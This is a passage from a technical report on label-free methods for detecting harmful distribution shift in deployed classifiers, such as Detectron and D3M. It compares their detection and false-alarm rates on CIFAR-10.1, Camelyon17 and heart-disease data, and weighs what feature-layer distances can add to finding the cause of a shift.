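Another label-free approach tests whether the training data determine the correct labels for the new images. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train new classifiers to match the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on the new images wherever they can. If these classifiers can easily label the foggy buses "car" and still do well on clear images, the training data don't determine how to label a foggy bus.

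Detectron trains a classifier with a loss that rewards it for spreading its probability on new images over every class except the one the deployed model predicts. Each of the $m$ new images has a weight of $1/(m+1)$, so disagreeing with the deployed model on all of them counts for less than classifying one more training image correctly. Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the new images on which the previous ones still agreed with the deployed model, and records the total share of new images on which they disagreed with it. It raises an alarm if this share is higher than in 95% of trial runs on ordinary images.

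The table gives the share of trials in which Detectron and a variant of Mahalanobis distance each detected a shift. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10, and the Camelyon17 images come from a new hospital. The heart data are patient records, not images.

| New data | Inputs per trial | Mahalanobis variant | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 5% | 37% |
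| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 4% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 16% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 89% | 96% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 11% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 66% | 82% |

All three shifts reduce accuracy, and the distance did not detect the one in CIFAR-10.1 at all. Because none of the shifts is harmless, these results don't show whether Detectron would raise an alarm for a harmless one.

Amoukou and colleagues argue that disagreement between classifiers often doesn't mean the deployed model is wrong. The model may correctly label every bus photographed in fog, even if another classifier that is equally good on clear images would get them all wrong. Disagreement therefore measures how much error is possible rather than how much occurs. On a health dataset, with batches of 8,593 records, Detectron, which relies on disagreement, caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou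 and colleagues' own method caught 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

The comparison's setup may explain some of that gap. Detectron raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 trials on batches of 100 taken before any shift had begun. A test calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate should have raised about 85, so something other than harmless shift probably set it off.

Detectron also has to keep the training data and train new classifiers for each batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both with D3M, the method in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train the last layer as a probability distribution over possible outputs, draw many alternative sets of predictions from it, and record the largest disagreement with the model's usual predictions. A model trained on earlier patients lost little accuracy on hospital records from 2018 onwards, and D3M raised few alarms.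 When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that included other age groups, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

D3M's results varied widely between runs on small batches. With 50 heart-disease records, it detected the shift 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues also allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, while their figures for Detectron match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%, which gives D3M an advantage in the comparison.

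D3M varies only the last step of the network, so it depends on what the final features contain. If a bicycle's features fall in the middle of the car features, all the alternative predictions will probably be "car", and the monitor would find no disagreement however many bicycles appear.

### What layer distances can add

None of these monitors shows what has changed, but layer distances might help identify it. In OpenMIBOOD, for example, adding the earlier layers greatly improved the detection of new scanners. If an error-rate monitor raises an alarm and distances have risen sharply in layers near the input, an operator might check the scanner or camera first. This is only a hint, since noise can also affect late layers and the best depth for detecting pacemakers differed between networks. None of the studies of harmful shift described here tested layer distances for this purpose.

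Distances are available immediately, while labels may take weeks. Amoukou and colleagues' method could use distances, since it works in principle with any score that correlates with error, but the correlation has to hold after the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that practitioners often use feature drift as a proxy for lost performance, although the two correlate only weakly. Schneider and colleagues' predictions of accuracy from feature movement also got much worse when the corruption changed.

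An alarm based on distance can flag a harmless shift and miss a harmful one. With the invented early-layer distances from the start of this report, an alarm set at 3.5 flags the foggy bus, which a classifier may still label correctly, and misses the clear-day bicycle, which the classifier can't label correctly.

Distances could still help an operator decide which images to label. The most distant images are good candidates for finding out what has changed, much as in Rabanser and colleagues' procedure. But they aren't a random sample, so the operator can't use the error rate on them directly in a test of the running risk. An operator who can label 100 images a week might choose 80 at random to estimate the error and the 20 most distant to look for a cause.
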